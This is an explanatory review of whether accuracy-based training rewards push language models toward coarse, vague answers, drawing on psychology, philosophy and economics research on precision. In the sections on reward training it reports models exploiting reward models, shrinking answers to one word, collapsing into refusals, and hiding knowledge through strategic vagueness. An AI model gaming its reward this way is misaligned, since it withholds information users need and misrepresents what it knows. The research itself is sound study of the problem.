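# Do accuracy-focused rewards teach language models to retreat into vague answers?

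## What a vague answer is, and why rewards might produce one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them with rewards, which are numerical scores for the model's answers, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Many of these scores depend on whether an answer is true. But a true answer can contain very little information, and an answer with fewer claims is easier to get right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a factuality score alone, and it learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Researchers disagree about whether rewards for accuracy generally have this effect, and whether they also make the remaining statements vaguer.

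### One question at four grain sizes

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so "December 1958", "1958" and "the 1950s" are also correct answers.

Each of these four correct answers picks out a set of days, and each set contains the one before it. If Bils was born on 1 December 1958, he was also born in December 1958, in 1958, and in the 1950s. The answers differ in grain size, which is how finely an answer divides the possibilities. A coarser answer has a larger grain size and is true in more possible cases, so it is at least as likely to be correct, whatever the person answering knows. In probability notation, if set A lies inside set B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

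How much a coarser answer helps depends on what that person knows. The table gives two people's chances of guessing right at each grain size, assuming that every day they cannot rule out is equally likely.

| Grain size of the guess | Days covered | Chance if one knows only the year | Chance if one knows only the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| A month (December) | 31 | 8.5% | 0.8% |
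| A year | 365 | 100% | 10% |
| A decade | 3,652 | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee holds only between nested answers. "The 1940s" covers ten times as many days as "1958", and it is false.

Coarser answers are less informative, meaning they do less to narrow down the possibilities the asker cares about. How precise an answer needs to be depends on why someone is asking. "The 1950s" is enough to work out whether Bils could remember the 1969 moon landing, but even "1958" is useless for sending a birthday card. Yaniv and Foster's 1995 paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the choice of grain size as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and much of the later research builds on that idea.

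### What a coarse answer is not

A speaker who is unsure of the date can also hedge, which means expressing doubt about an answer without changing its content. "Perhaps 22 March 1958" and "22 March 1958, but I'm only about 70% sure" are both hedges. The speaker has been candid, but the date is still wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, treat hedging and coarsening as separate ways to convey uncertainty. For example, an inflation forecaster can attach a probability to "5%" or say "4–6%" instead.

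Abstention is declining to answer, as in "I don't know". *Conversational pragmatics* (Martín-Luengo, Luna and Shtyrov, 2023) studies this choice in people and calls it the report option, where a speaker has a candidate answer in mind and decides whether to give or withhold it. An abstention and an absurdly coarse answer such as "at some time in the past" leave the asker equally ignorant, because neither excludes any dates. They can still earn different marks, because a grader may count the coarse answer as correct and the abstention as not attempted.

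A longer answer can omit a fact without making the remaining ones coarser. A biography of Bils, for example, can leave out his date of birth and give everything else in full. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between amount of information and coarseness with sentences about skateboarders. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" as Tony Hawk's birthplace makes the sentence coarser. Adding "and set a new record" to a sentence about a skateboarder who won a competition supplies more information without changing the level of detail. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because long answers are usually scored by counting claims. Omitting the date of birth lowers the count, but shortening "1 December 1958" to "1958" may not, since either can count as one supported claim.

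A statement can be true and precise but off-topic. Chen and colleagues asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then gave many correct, specific facts about that subject but nothing more about Wildes.

An ambiguous answer has two or more meanings. "12/1/58" means 1 December to an American reader and 12 January to a British one, and each reading names a single day. The speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* points out. The speaker can't clarify "the 1950s" this way, because it has only one meaning.

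The last kind is words with no exact limit, such as "tall". Philosophers usually reserve the term "vague" for these. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not settle it. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) contrasts "tall" with "taller than 185cm", which is coarse but has an exact limit. "The 1950s" is also coarse, but it begins and ends on known days. In everyday speech, "vague" can also mean unusually general, and a vague answer in that sense is a coarse one.

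Vague words can even be more informative than precise ones. Égré and Spector imagine a speaker who thinks that about 40 people attended an event, counting in tens, and can rule out only 0 and 80. The narrowest safe interval is "between 10 and 70". "Around 40" tells the listener more because it also conveys that the middle values are more likely. The gap between the speaker's and listener's beliefs, measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.65 with "around 40" and 0.89 with the interval.

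### Two hard cases

Suppose a quizmaster asks who composed the opera *Fidelio*, and a contestant replies "a European composer". The reply is true of Beethoven and of thousands of others. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if one could produce it from the question with the name blanked out, such as "Earth" for where somebody was born. "A composer" is trivial by that test, but "European" adds just enough information to make the reply a coarse answer, though a very poor one. The quizmaster wanted a name and will mark the reply wrong, but a fact-checker would mark it right.

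The reply "It depends on several factors" is harder to classify when a patient has asked how long recovery from knee surgery takes. It excludes no recovery time, so it is not a coarse answer about duration. It makes a true statement about a related matter, what recovery time depends on, but works as an abstention on the question asked. It still counts as vague under the broad definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, where a vague answer is one that does not settle the question. Égré and Spector, however, distinguish irrelevance from vagueness.

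The same words can also begin a good answer. The patient has not said which operation it was, and a doctor who continues "a few weeks after keyhole surgery, several months after a knee replacement" has given two fairly precise answers and said when each applies. The problem arises when the doctor stops before adding them. A checker that looks only for false claims will find none in that shorter answer.

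### Retreat or proper match

A coarse answer is often the right one. Yona and colleagues observe that people asked for someone's date of birth will give the full date for their own son, perhaps only the year or decade for a celebrity, and say "I don't know" for a stranger. In terms of the table above, a person who knows only the year should answer "1958".

Strategic vagueness means giving a less specific answer than one's knowledge supports because the less specific answer is better rewarded. For example, someone who knows the exact year might answer "the 1950s" to be safe, because the examiner gives full marks for either. A language model can do this without any plan or intention, as long as training has made the better-rewarded answer more probable.

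A shift towards coarser answers during training therefore proves little by itself. ChatGPT's three replies about Bils agreed on the year but not the day, which suggests that the model had information about the year and made up the rest. Training it to answer "1958" would have been an improvement, but training it to answer "the 1950s" would have hidden information it had. To distinguish these cases, researchers need an estimate of the model's knowledge that doesn't depend on a single answer, for instance one from repeated sampling.

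### How rewards train a model

The model in training is called the policy, because for any question it assigns probabilities to possible answers. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes the usual cycle. The policy generates several answers to a question, a checker gives each a score of 1 or 0, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. Chen and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, in which the update depends on how far each answer's reward is above or below its group's average.

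Suppose the policy answers the question about Bils four times, giving three wrong dates and "1958" once. If the checker accepts the year, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives "1958" a score of +0.75 and each wrong date −0.25, so the policy becomes more likely to answer with the year. If the checker requires the full date, all four answers score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

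Rewards differ in where the score comes from. A preference reward predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Lambert (2025) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then adjust the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. The second model only approximates what people like, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the first model can learn to exploit its errors.

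A correctness reward depends on whether the answer, or its claims, are judged right. For a short answer, a program or another language model compares it with a stored reference answer. For a long answer, software splits the text into claims and looks for evidence for each, often by web search. The share of claims that are supported is the answer's factual precision. These checks avoid guesswork about taste. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, cautions that rewards based on checking usually cover only a narrow notion of quality.

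### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting a retreat into vagueness can now be put as four premises:

1. Coarser answers are more often right.
2. The reward carries no charge for coarseness.
3. The policy produces coarse answers often enough for training to reinforce them.
4. No other pressure outweighs this.

If all four hold, training should make answers vaguer than the model's knowledge requires. Some of the four are better supported than others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

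If a coarse answer contains a finer one, as a decade contains a year, it must be right at least as often, so only the size of the gain needs measuring. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, expect a large gain in people because a coarse answer is compatible with more true values and because people typically remember the gist after they have forgotten the details. Yaniv and Foster asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and calculated that 5% of their best guesses would have been right on the finest scale and 67% on the second-coarsest. The equivalent test for a model is to grade its answers to the same questions at several levels of precision. The gain will be small where the model has confused one person with another, because the decade is then probably wrong too.

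To check whether a reward penalizes coarse answers, one can score a true specific answer and a true coarse one and compare the results, without training a model. Factual precision alone doesn't penalize coarseness. It doesn't reward length either: Chen and colleagues point out that one correct fact and fifty correct facts both score perfectly, although one is far easier to produce. Comparison with a reference answer can impose the maximum penalty, giving "1958" a score of zero when the reference is a full date. Experimenters who ask people for interval estimates face a similar difficulty. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, paying for accuracy encourages people to widen their intervals, and paying for narrowness raises the problem of how much to pay.

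*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), a paper on exploration in training, notes that a policy can improve only on answers it has already sampled. If it never says "1958", a reward for "1958" has no effect. The argument that rewards produce vagueness therefore depends on how often models give coarse answers before training starts. Yona and colleagues found that models by default tend to give specific answers that are often wrong, which is evidence against the argument for short factual questions. For long answers, Chen and colleagues note that the more factual responses tend to be shorter, so a policy that samples several responses will often produce a short one that scores well. Training may therefore reinforce omission much more easily than coarseness.

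The last premise is the hardest to test, because so many things could outweigh the incentive to give coarse answers. Social norms outweigh it among people. Yaniv and Foster argue that conversation demands a reasonable amount of information, and an estimate of "2–20%" for next year's inflation is likely to be right but too vague to satisfy anyone who asked. A reward based on human preferences might therefore discourage vague answers somewhat. Developers can also add a reward for detail or relevance, or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without each of these rewards and penalties and measure the grain size of its answers.

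A model can also raise its reward through shortcuts other than coarse answers. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five published methods of training for factuality and concluded that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. Under one method, answers to long-form prompts shrank to a single word, and some runs of another collapsed into refusals. Both results suggest that a model trained to avoid errors may learn to give very short answers or refuse before it learns to give vague ones.

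## How people choose how precise to be

People also choose how precise to be whenever they answer a question from memory, and psychologists have measured how they choose. Most of the experiments ask for numbers, such as dates, distances and ages, because the width of an answer like "1920–30" measures its precision, or grain size. A few experiments also varied the payment for coarse and precise answers, which is the closest human parallel to changing a model's reward.

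### Picking a scale

Yaniv and Foster told the 44 students in their first study to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Each of the 42 questions came with four to six scales. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, the coarsest scale was a single interval covering the whole range. The others split that range into centuries, half-centuries, decades, five-year periods and single years. For each question, students chose one scale and marked one interval on it.

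The table compares how students' answers did on each scale with a calculation of how their best guesses would have done if they had used that scale for every question.

| Scale | Correct, among answers given on this scale | Correct, if every best guess had used this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 67% |
| 3 | 37% | 43% |
| 4 | 46% | 24% |
| 5 | 55% | 13% |
| 6 (finest) | 56% | 5% |

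The last column covers the same questions on every scale, and it shows a large gain from coarser answers. The middle column is nearly flat, except at the coarsest scale, where no answer could be wrong. Students used fine scales for questions they knew well and coarser ones for questions they knew less about, so their coarse answers were wrong about as often as their precise ones. Someone who saw only the answers people chose to give would therefore miss most of the advantage of coarseness.

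The students could have been right every time by marking the coarsest scale, but they used it for only 16% of their answers. Yaniv and Foster found that 46% of the other answers were correct. People in casual conversation seem willing to be wrong about half the time in order to say something useful.

### Asking for near-certainty

The second study replaced the casual setting with instructions that stressed accuracy. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for a low and a high estimate of each quantity, far enough apart to be 95% sure that the true value lay between them. Only 43% of the intervals contained it, and no participant came close to 95%. The intervals were not significantly wider than those in the first study, despite the new instructions. In a third study, 44 people gave a best guess and a "plus or minus" figure, and 45% of the resulting ranges contained the true value.

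For their intervals to contain the true answer 95% of the time, the most cautious person in the second study would have had to make every interval five times as wide, and the median person 17 times. If someone estimated the population of the United States at 200–260 million, an interval five times as wide would be 80–380 million, and one 17 times as wide would run from below zero to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster report that students who see such figures in class call the wider estimates worthless.

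Earlier research had found the same thing. Alpert and Raiffa first reported in 1969 that students' 98% intervals missed the true value 42% of the time, and that warnings did not eliminate the problem. Expertise doesn't seem to eliminate it either. Business managers' 90% intervals about their own industries contained the true value between 38% and 58% of the time.

People may give narrow intervals because they overestimate what they know. They may also know that a narrow interval is risky but dislike giving a useless answer. Yaniv and Foster emphasize the second explanation and point to the timing of social rewards. A listener notices at once that an estimate is too wide to be useful, but may learn much later, or never, that a narrow one was wrong. Hit rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict intervals that are too narrow.

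Yaniv and Foster also cite a 1993 experiment by Bar-Hillel and Neter that bears more directly on rewards. Participants read a description of a person and predicted the person's category, such as the physics department or the natural sciences as a whole. They often chose the narrower category, even in a study where the broader one had the higher expected payoff. If people generally behave this way, higher rewards for broad answers won't always produce them. But the participants may have misjudged the odds, because a description that sounds like a physicist makes "physics" feel likely.

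Within each study, people's wider intervals still tended to have larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. A listener who ignored the stated 95% confidence and used the width as a rough forecast of the error would have done fairly well.

### Confidence first, then grain size

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) gives a more detailed account of the choice, dividing it into two steps. In the first, called monitoring, a person estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be right. In the second, called control, the person uses those estimates to decide which answer to give.

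They compared two rules for the second step. Under the simpler rule, which they call satisficing, people give the most precise answer whose chance of being right passes some threshold. A witness with a threshold of 90% might consider the exact minute of an accident, then the nearest five minutes, then the nearest quarter of an hour, and stop at the first answer she is 90% sure of. Under the other, people work out the expected value of every candidate answer and choose the answer with the highest.

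In the first experiment, 40 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions twice, once with a narrow interval or exact figure and once with an interval about five times as wide. They then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to submit. They submitted the precise one 41% of the time. Of all the precise answers, 32% were correct, compared with 75% of the coarse ones and 59% of those the students submitted. The students were also sensible about when to submit the coarse answer. The precise answer was right 50% of the time when they submitted it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the coarse one instead.

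In the second experiment, 32 students also rated their confidence in each answer. A threshold on confidence in the precise answer predicted 81% of their choices, while always guessing "coarse" would have predicted 70%. Adding confidence in the coarse answer improved the predictions very little, which is evidence for the simpler rule that uses only confidence in the precise answer. The students were overconfident, especially about their precise answers, which they gave an average 45% chance of being right when 28% were. For coarse answers, the figures were 71% and 65%. Someone this overconfident who follows the threshold rule will give precise answers too often, without meaning to take the extra risk.

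Goldsmith and colleagues also asked five people to think aloud while answering. Some began with a figure and widened it, while others began with a broad answer and narrowed it. Someone narrowing an answer about President Kennedy's age when he died might say that he was young, then a bit over 40, then "between 40 and 45". Either way, people settled on the most precise answer they felt safe with. Nobody compared the merits of several finished answers, as the expected-value rule would require.

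### Changing the payoff

In the third experiment, people earned 1 shekel, about 25 US cents at the time, for a correct coarse answer and lost 1 shekel for any wrong answer. A correct precise answer earned 5 shekels on half the questions and 2 shekels on the other half.

Let *p* be the chance that the precise answer is right and *q* the chance that the coarse one is. The coarse answer has an expected payoff of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. The precise answer has an expected payoff of 6*p* − 1 at the higher rate and 3*p* − 1 at the lower, so it is the better bet when *p* exceeds *q*/3 at the higher rate and 2*q*/3 at the lower. Someone who is 30% sure of the year and 60% sure of the decade should give the year if a correct year pays 5 shekels, and the decade if it pays 2.

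The 31 students whose answers Goldsmith and colleagues analysed did respond to the money:

| | Correct precise answer pays 2 | Correct precise answer pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise answers, as a share of all answers | 19% | 29% |
| Estimated confidence threshold for a precise answer | 74% | 58% |
| Correct, among the precise answers given | 65% | 45% |
| Correct, among all answers given | 56% | 51% |

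This is good evidence that people adjust grain size to suit a reward, because the same students answered under both rates and the experimenters swapped the sets of questions between groups. But the students adjusted less than the payoffs warranted. At the higher rate, always giving the precise answer would have earned 17.9 shekels over 40 questions, and always giving the coarse one only 9.6, yet the students gave coarse answers to 71% of those questions. Their own mixture earned 20.0 shekels, more than either fixed policy, because they were fairly good at telling which precise answers were likely to be right. Adapting to the rates gained them almost nothing, though, since average earnings fell only from 14.6 to 14.0 shekels when the researchers scored each set of choices under the other set's payoffs.

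*Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) reports a later pair of experiments that changed the penalty instead. Students read an invented police interview about an argument in a pub and an assault, then answered 22 questions about the numbers in it. In the second experiment, 48 students could give an exact value or an interval of any width. A correct exact value earned 2 shekels, and a correct interval earned less the wider it was. A wrong answer cost 1 shekel on half the questions and 10 on the rest. The experimenters also told the students they would mark "completely uninformative" answers as wrong.

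The tenfold penalty raised the share of coarse answers from 40% to 47% and the estimated confidence threshold from 60% to 73%. The students gave less information as a result, but they were no more accurate. About two-thirds of the answers were right under either penalty. The higher threshold affected fewer than three questions per student on average, too few to make a difference to accuracy.

These two experiments test only part of the argument about rewards, since both paid less for coarse answers than for precise ones. If every correct answer had earned the same, a coarse answer would always have had an expected payoff at least as high as that of any precise answer it contained. A reward for factual precision alone is closer to that equal payment. We can't infer from the students' modest response to unequal payments how coarse their answers would have been under equal ones.

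The first of the 2005 experiments tested the effect of memory, without monetary incentives. Seventy-two students took the test immediately, a day later or a week later, and chose between an exact figure and an interval of fixed width. The share of coarse answers rose from 43% to 61% and then to 75%. The estimated threshold stayed near 80%, so the students seem to have chosen coarse answers more often because they were less sure, with no change in their standards. From the first day to the seventh, the accuracy of the answers they chose fell only from 49% to 45%, although the accuracy of exact figures fell from 30% to 21%.

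### When no answer is both safe and informative

Under the threshold rule, someone who knows almost nothing about *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* should answer that the film came out "between 1880 and 1970" if that is the narrowest range they feel 80% sure of. Most people would find that answer ridiculous. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second requirement, that an answer must also be informative enough to be worth giving.

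In Ackerman and Goldsmith's two-criterion model, a person looks for the most precise answer that is both likely enough to be right and narrow enough to be useful. With moderate knowledge, some answers meet both criteria, and the model makes the same predictions as the old one. With poor knowledge, there may be no such answer, because any answer narrow enough to be useful is too likely to be wrong. Ackerman and Goldsmith predicted that people in this position would often give a narrow answer despite the risk.

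How informative an answer needs to be depends on the question and the audience. In preparatory work for one study, Israeli students accepted "1920–1950" as a reasonable answer to when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president of the United States. The same students rejected an equally wide range, "1900–1930", for when David Ben-Gurion immigrated. Ben-Gurion was Israel's first prime minister, and every Israeli high-school student learns about him.

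In the first experiment, 24 students answered 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones. They could use intervals of any width and aimed to be as helpful as possible to a friend who had asked. If they had applied one confidence threshold throughout, they would have widened their answers to the very hard questions until they were about as confident in them as in the others. They did widen them, but not enough. Their confidence averaged 71% on the moderately hard questions and 60% on the very hard ones, and they were right on 63% and 37% respectively.

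Ackerman and Goldsmith then estimated each student's threshold from their confidence ratings, and the average was 69%. Students broke their own threshold on 45% of the very hard questions and 27% of the moderately hard ones. These estimates are indirect, and a second method of finding the threshold gave higher violation rates of 56% and 35%. But both methods found more violations on the very hard questions, which random noise in the ratings would not explain.

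Two further experiments tested other explanations. The first tested whether students gave risky answers only because they could hedge them with a low confidence rating. Another 24 students, who gave no ratings at that stage, chose almost the same grain sizes and were right about as often. The second tested whether something about the very hard questions other than their difficulty explained the results. It used only very hard questions, and 24 students read the answers to half of them beforehand in short texts that they were supposedly rating for novelty. Students broke their threshold on 25% of the questions whose answers they had seen and 45% of the rest.

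In the last experiment, students could also reply "don't know". They didn't need this option to avoid being wrong, since they could always answer "between 0 and 10 million". Still, they replied "don't know" to 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the moderately hard ones, mostly when their confidence was low. Threshold violations fell to 17% overall, about half the rate in the first experiment, and the gap between the two kinds of question nearly disappeared.

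The "don't know" option did much less for accuracy. Among the answers students still gave, 65% were right on the moderately hard questions and 39% on the very hard ones, almost the same as the 63% and 37% in the first experiment. Students withheld the answers they felt unsure of, but on the very hard questions they were badly overconfident about the answers they gave. Saying "don't know" lets people avoid choosing between a safe answer and a useful one, but it can't correct their misjudgments about what they know.

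The students in these experiments received the same payment or course credit whatever they answered. Ordinary conversational manners kept them from giving very wide intervals. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that manners also limit how often people say "don't know", because a person who says it to every question looks unhelpful.

### What makes a guess good

Philosophers have tried to state the trade-off exactly. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, imagine that Latif has offers from four law schools. Past applicants' choices suggest a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange one, although at 70% it is slightly more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%. They argue that a good guess never includes one option while leaving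 out a more likely one.

They explain such patterns by assuming that a guesser wants both to be right and to rule out alternatives. In their model, the expected value of a guess is its probability multiplied by *J* raised to the power of the share of options it rules out. The number *J* represents how much the guesser cares about being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four options, so its value is 0.38 × *J*^0.75. The table shows the expected values for four values of *J*, with the best guess in bold.

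| *J* | Yale | Yale or Harvard | Yale, Harvard or Stanford | One of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.88 | **1.00** |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 | **1.05** | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.27 | **1.52** | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 20 | **3.59** | 3.04 | 1.86 | 1.00 |

When *J* is 1, informativeness doesn't count, and the best guess is the empty one. That row corresponds to a reward with no penalty for coarse answers. As *J* rises, the best guess becomes narrower, even though the guesser's beliefs about Latif stay the same.

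In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst and Mandelkern later used the model to explain why people's intervals are too narrow. They argue that a person asked for a 90% interval gives a guess instead, trading some confidence for informativeness. They cite a study in which people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. The average estimate was six, although anyone who had followed the instruction should have said nine. In another study they cite, people's 99% intervals were no wider than their 75% intervals. These findings support the idea that people knowingly give risky answers, but people may also be overconfident, since their 90% intervals usually contain the right answer only 40–60% of the time.

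One reader of the post objected that giving a narrow interval is still irrational for someone who understands the request and would be paid for meeting it. The reply was that even paying for good calibration can reward useless answers. If an experimenter pays people for getting exactly nine intervals out of ten right, their best strategy is to give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong.

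Experimental evidence also counts against the model itself. In a study described in *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025), people looked at a box of coloured balls and guessed which colour someone would draw at random, naming as many colours as they liked. The model fitted most of the results well, but it failed for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three.

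Quillien and his co-authors explain this by treating a guess as a compressed picture of the probabilities. If there are five red balls, three blue and three yellow, "red or blue" wrongly suggests that blue is likelier than yellow. On this view, people avoid some levels of precision because the answer would mislead, however well it balances accuracy and informativeness. The objection is compatible with the general idea of a trade-off, but it counts against measuring informativeness only by the number of options ruled out. Skipper also keeps the trade-off in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, but replaces Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, arguing that it breaks some plausible rules for good guesses.

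### Speakers who want something from the listener

The speakers so far were all trying to be helpful. Economists have also studied speakers who gain from misleading the listener, and the classic result comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a project needs somewhere between £0 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the department head knows the amount. The finance officer wants to grant exactly what the project needs, but the head wants £10,000 more. Both mind large misses much more than small ones, and the officer cannot check what the head says.

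The head can't credibly give exact figures. If the officer believed them, the head would add £10,000 to each, and an officer who expects this will stop taking them at face value. But the head can credibly say whether the project needs more or less than £30,000. The officer then grants the middle of the range, which is £15,000 for "less" and £65,000 for "more". A head who needs exactly £30,000 would like £40,000, which is £25,000 away from both grants, and so has no preference between the two messages. A head who needs less prefers the smaller grant and one who needs more prefers the larger, so neither gains by lying.

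The head's messages can be more precise when the head and the officer have closer interests. If the head wanted only £5,000 extra, three ranges would be possible, and if the head wanted £25,000 extra or more, the officer could learn nothing from any message. The messages are coarse because the officer has reason to distrust precise ones, whereas in the argument about training, the reward favours coarse answers because a checker is more likely to mark them right.

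The two messages in this example have an exact boundary. In *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009), Lipman asks why so many ordinary words don't. Suppose someone has to describe a stranger to a friend who will collect him from the airport, and can only use the words "tall" and "short". If both people want the friend to find the right man, the best language has an exact height at which "short" becomes "tall", and blurring that boundary brings no benefit. Lipman argues that shared interests can explain why people use a few broad words, but not why those words lack exact boundaries. He suspects the explanation lies in the limits of human reasoning. Égré and Spector's work on "around 40" offers another possible answer, which is that speakers can use a word without exact limits to show which values they think are more likely.

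Experiments suggest that people with something to hide prefer a vague truth to a precise lie when they can choose. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011), pairs of players decided in turn whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the first player knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both players did better if both contributed, but the second did even better by letting the first contribute alone. The first player therefore had a reason to hide that value.

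When the rules allowed only precise messages, first players often falsely said that the value was high. When the rules also allowed vague messages, first players tended to send those when the value was intermediate and to say so outright when it was high. A careful second player could have inferred from a vague message that the value was intermediate and kept the money, but the second players did not seem to notice and went on contributing.

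## How listeners judge imprecise answers

Speakers who give narrow, risky answers presumably think that listeners prefer them to wide, safe ones. Yaniv and Foster (1995) tested this assumption in three experiments in which participants ranked different estimates of the same quantity by preference.

### Preferring a wrong answer

One question in Yaniv and Foster's third experiment was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the true number was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose "140–150", even though only "50–300" includes the true number. A program that marked answers only as right or wrong would have scored "50–300" higher.

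The participants already knew the true number, so they may have been judging how much the person behind each estimate knew. Someone who says "140–150" seems to have a fair idea of how many members the United Nations has, while someone who says "50–300" might know almost nothing. Ackerman and Goldsmith suggest that a speaker who gives an unacceptably coarse answer may even seem cynical.

*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged the speaker directly. Participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick estimates and later compared these with the truth. For example, aide A put federal spending on education in 1987 at $20–40 billion, aide B put it at $18–20 billion, and the true figure was $22.5 billion. For each pair of estimates, participants said which aide they would rather consult in future. Yaniv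 and Foster found that a formula combining an estimate's error with the width of its range predicted these choices, though they published no percentages.

Listeners might follow a simpler rule, treating the middle of each range as the speaker's best guess and preferring the guess closer to the truth. This rule would favour the narrow answer in both examples. The middle of "140–150" is 14 countries from the true number, and the middle of "50–300" is 16 away. Aide B's midpoint is off by $3.5 billion and aide A's by $7.5 billion. A difference of two countries seems too small to produce a 90% majority, but the $4 billion difference between the aides is large enough to matter.

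### Measuring error against width

Suppose John promises to be at a meeting at 5:00 and Bill promises to be there "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15. Yaniv and Foster use this example to argue that John's lateness seems worse because he committed to a more precise time.

They measure this effect with the normalised error, the distance between the truth and the middle of an interval, divided by the interval's width. An interval contains the truth if its normalised error is 0.5 or less. For "140–150", the normalised error is 14/10, or 1.4. For "50–300", it is 16/250, or 0.064.

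The 1995 model adds a penalty for width. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give its formula as:

*L* = |*t* − *m*| / *g* + *α* ln(*g*)

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the interval, *g* is its width, and *α* is the weight that listeners give to width. Listeners prefer the estimate with the lower *L*. Isengildina and Mattos report that Yaniv and Foster estimated *α* at 0.74. Because the formula uses a logarithm, making an interval ten times as wide adds the same penalty whatever its original width.

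The table applies the formula to the two estimates from the experiment and to two others that Yaniv and Foster use as an illustration. The true number is 159 for all four.

| Estimate | Normalised error | Width penalty | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–150 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 3.10 |
| 50–300 | 0.06 | 4.09 | 4.15 |
| 120–140 | 1.45 | 2.22 | 3.67 |
| 130–132 | 14.00 | 0.51 | 14.51 |

The formula gives the better score to "140–150", the answer that 90% chose. The preference flips at the weight that makes the two totals equal. The normalised errors differ by 1.336. One interval is 25 times as wide as the other, so the logarithms of their widths differ by ln(25), or 3.219. Dividing 1.336 by 3.219 gives a weight of 0.415. A listener with a lower weight would prefer "50–300", and one who did not care about width would have a weight of zero.

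Narrow answers don't always score better under this formula. "130–132" does far worse than "120–140", although both are wrong and their midpoints are almost the same. Listeners who behave as the formula predicts will penalize a speaker who is precise and badly wrong.

Oddly, however, the formula implies that the best-rated interval around any wrong midpoint just misses the truth. If an interval's midpoint is a distance *d* from the truth, the total is lowest when the width is *d*/*α*, which makes the normalised error equal to *α*. With a weight of 0.74, that error is above 0.5, the largest it can be when the interval contains the truth.

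Dorst and Mandelkern object that the measure can even reward an interval the speaker knows to be false. Suppose a speaker knows that a committee has either 10 or 20 members. "10–20" is certain to be right and gets a total of 2.20 in either case. "12–18" is certain to be wrong but gets 2.16, which is slightly better, because the formula gives credit for being close to the truth and no extra credit for being right. Real listeners would surely object to "12–18" if they knew what the speaker knew.

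### What listeners would pay for

Isengildina and Mattos tested whether people value accuracy in itself. They asked 39 economics students to imagine owning ten shares, bought at $45 each, and buying forecasts of the share price in six months. The standard forecast was a range of $48–52, cost $30, and was paired with a share price of $50. Students compared it with other forecasts offered at various prices. The researchers varied the width of the forecasts and the share price, so some ranges contained the share price and others missed it. If a student would buy "$49–51" for $36 but not for $38, the researchers recorded its value as $37.

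On average, students would pay $33.32 for a forecast that contained the share price and $26.86 for one that missed it. After allowing for differences in width and distance, which explain some of that gap, Isengildina and Mattos estimated that containing the price added about $4. This suggests that listeners give extra credit that the 1995 formula leaves out. That formula explained only 21% of the variation in what students would pay.

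In the best-fitting version of the analysis, each extra dollar of range width also reduced a forecast's value by $2.46, while containing the price added $4.10. Widening a range by $2 to include the price would therefore lower the forecast's value overall, unless the reduction in normalised error made up the difference.

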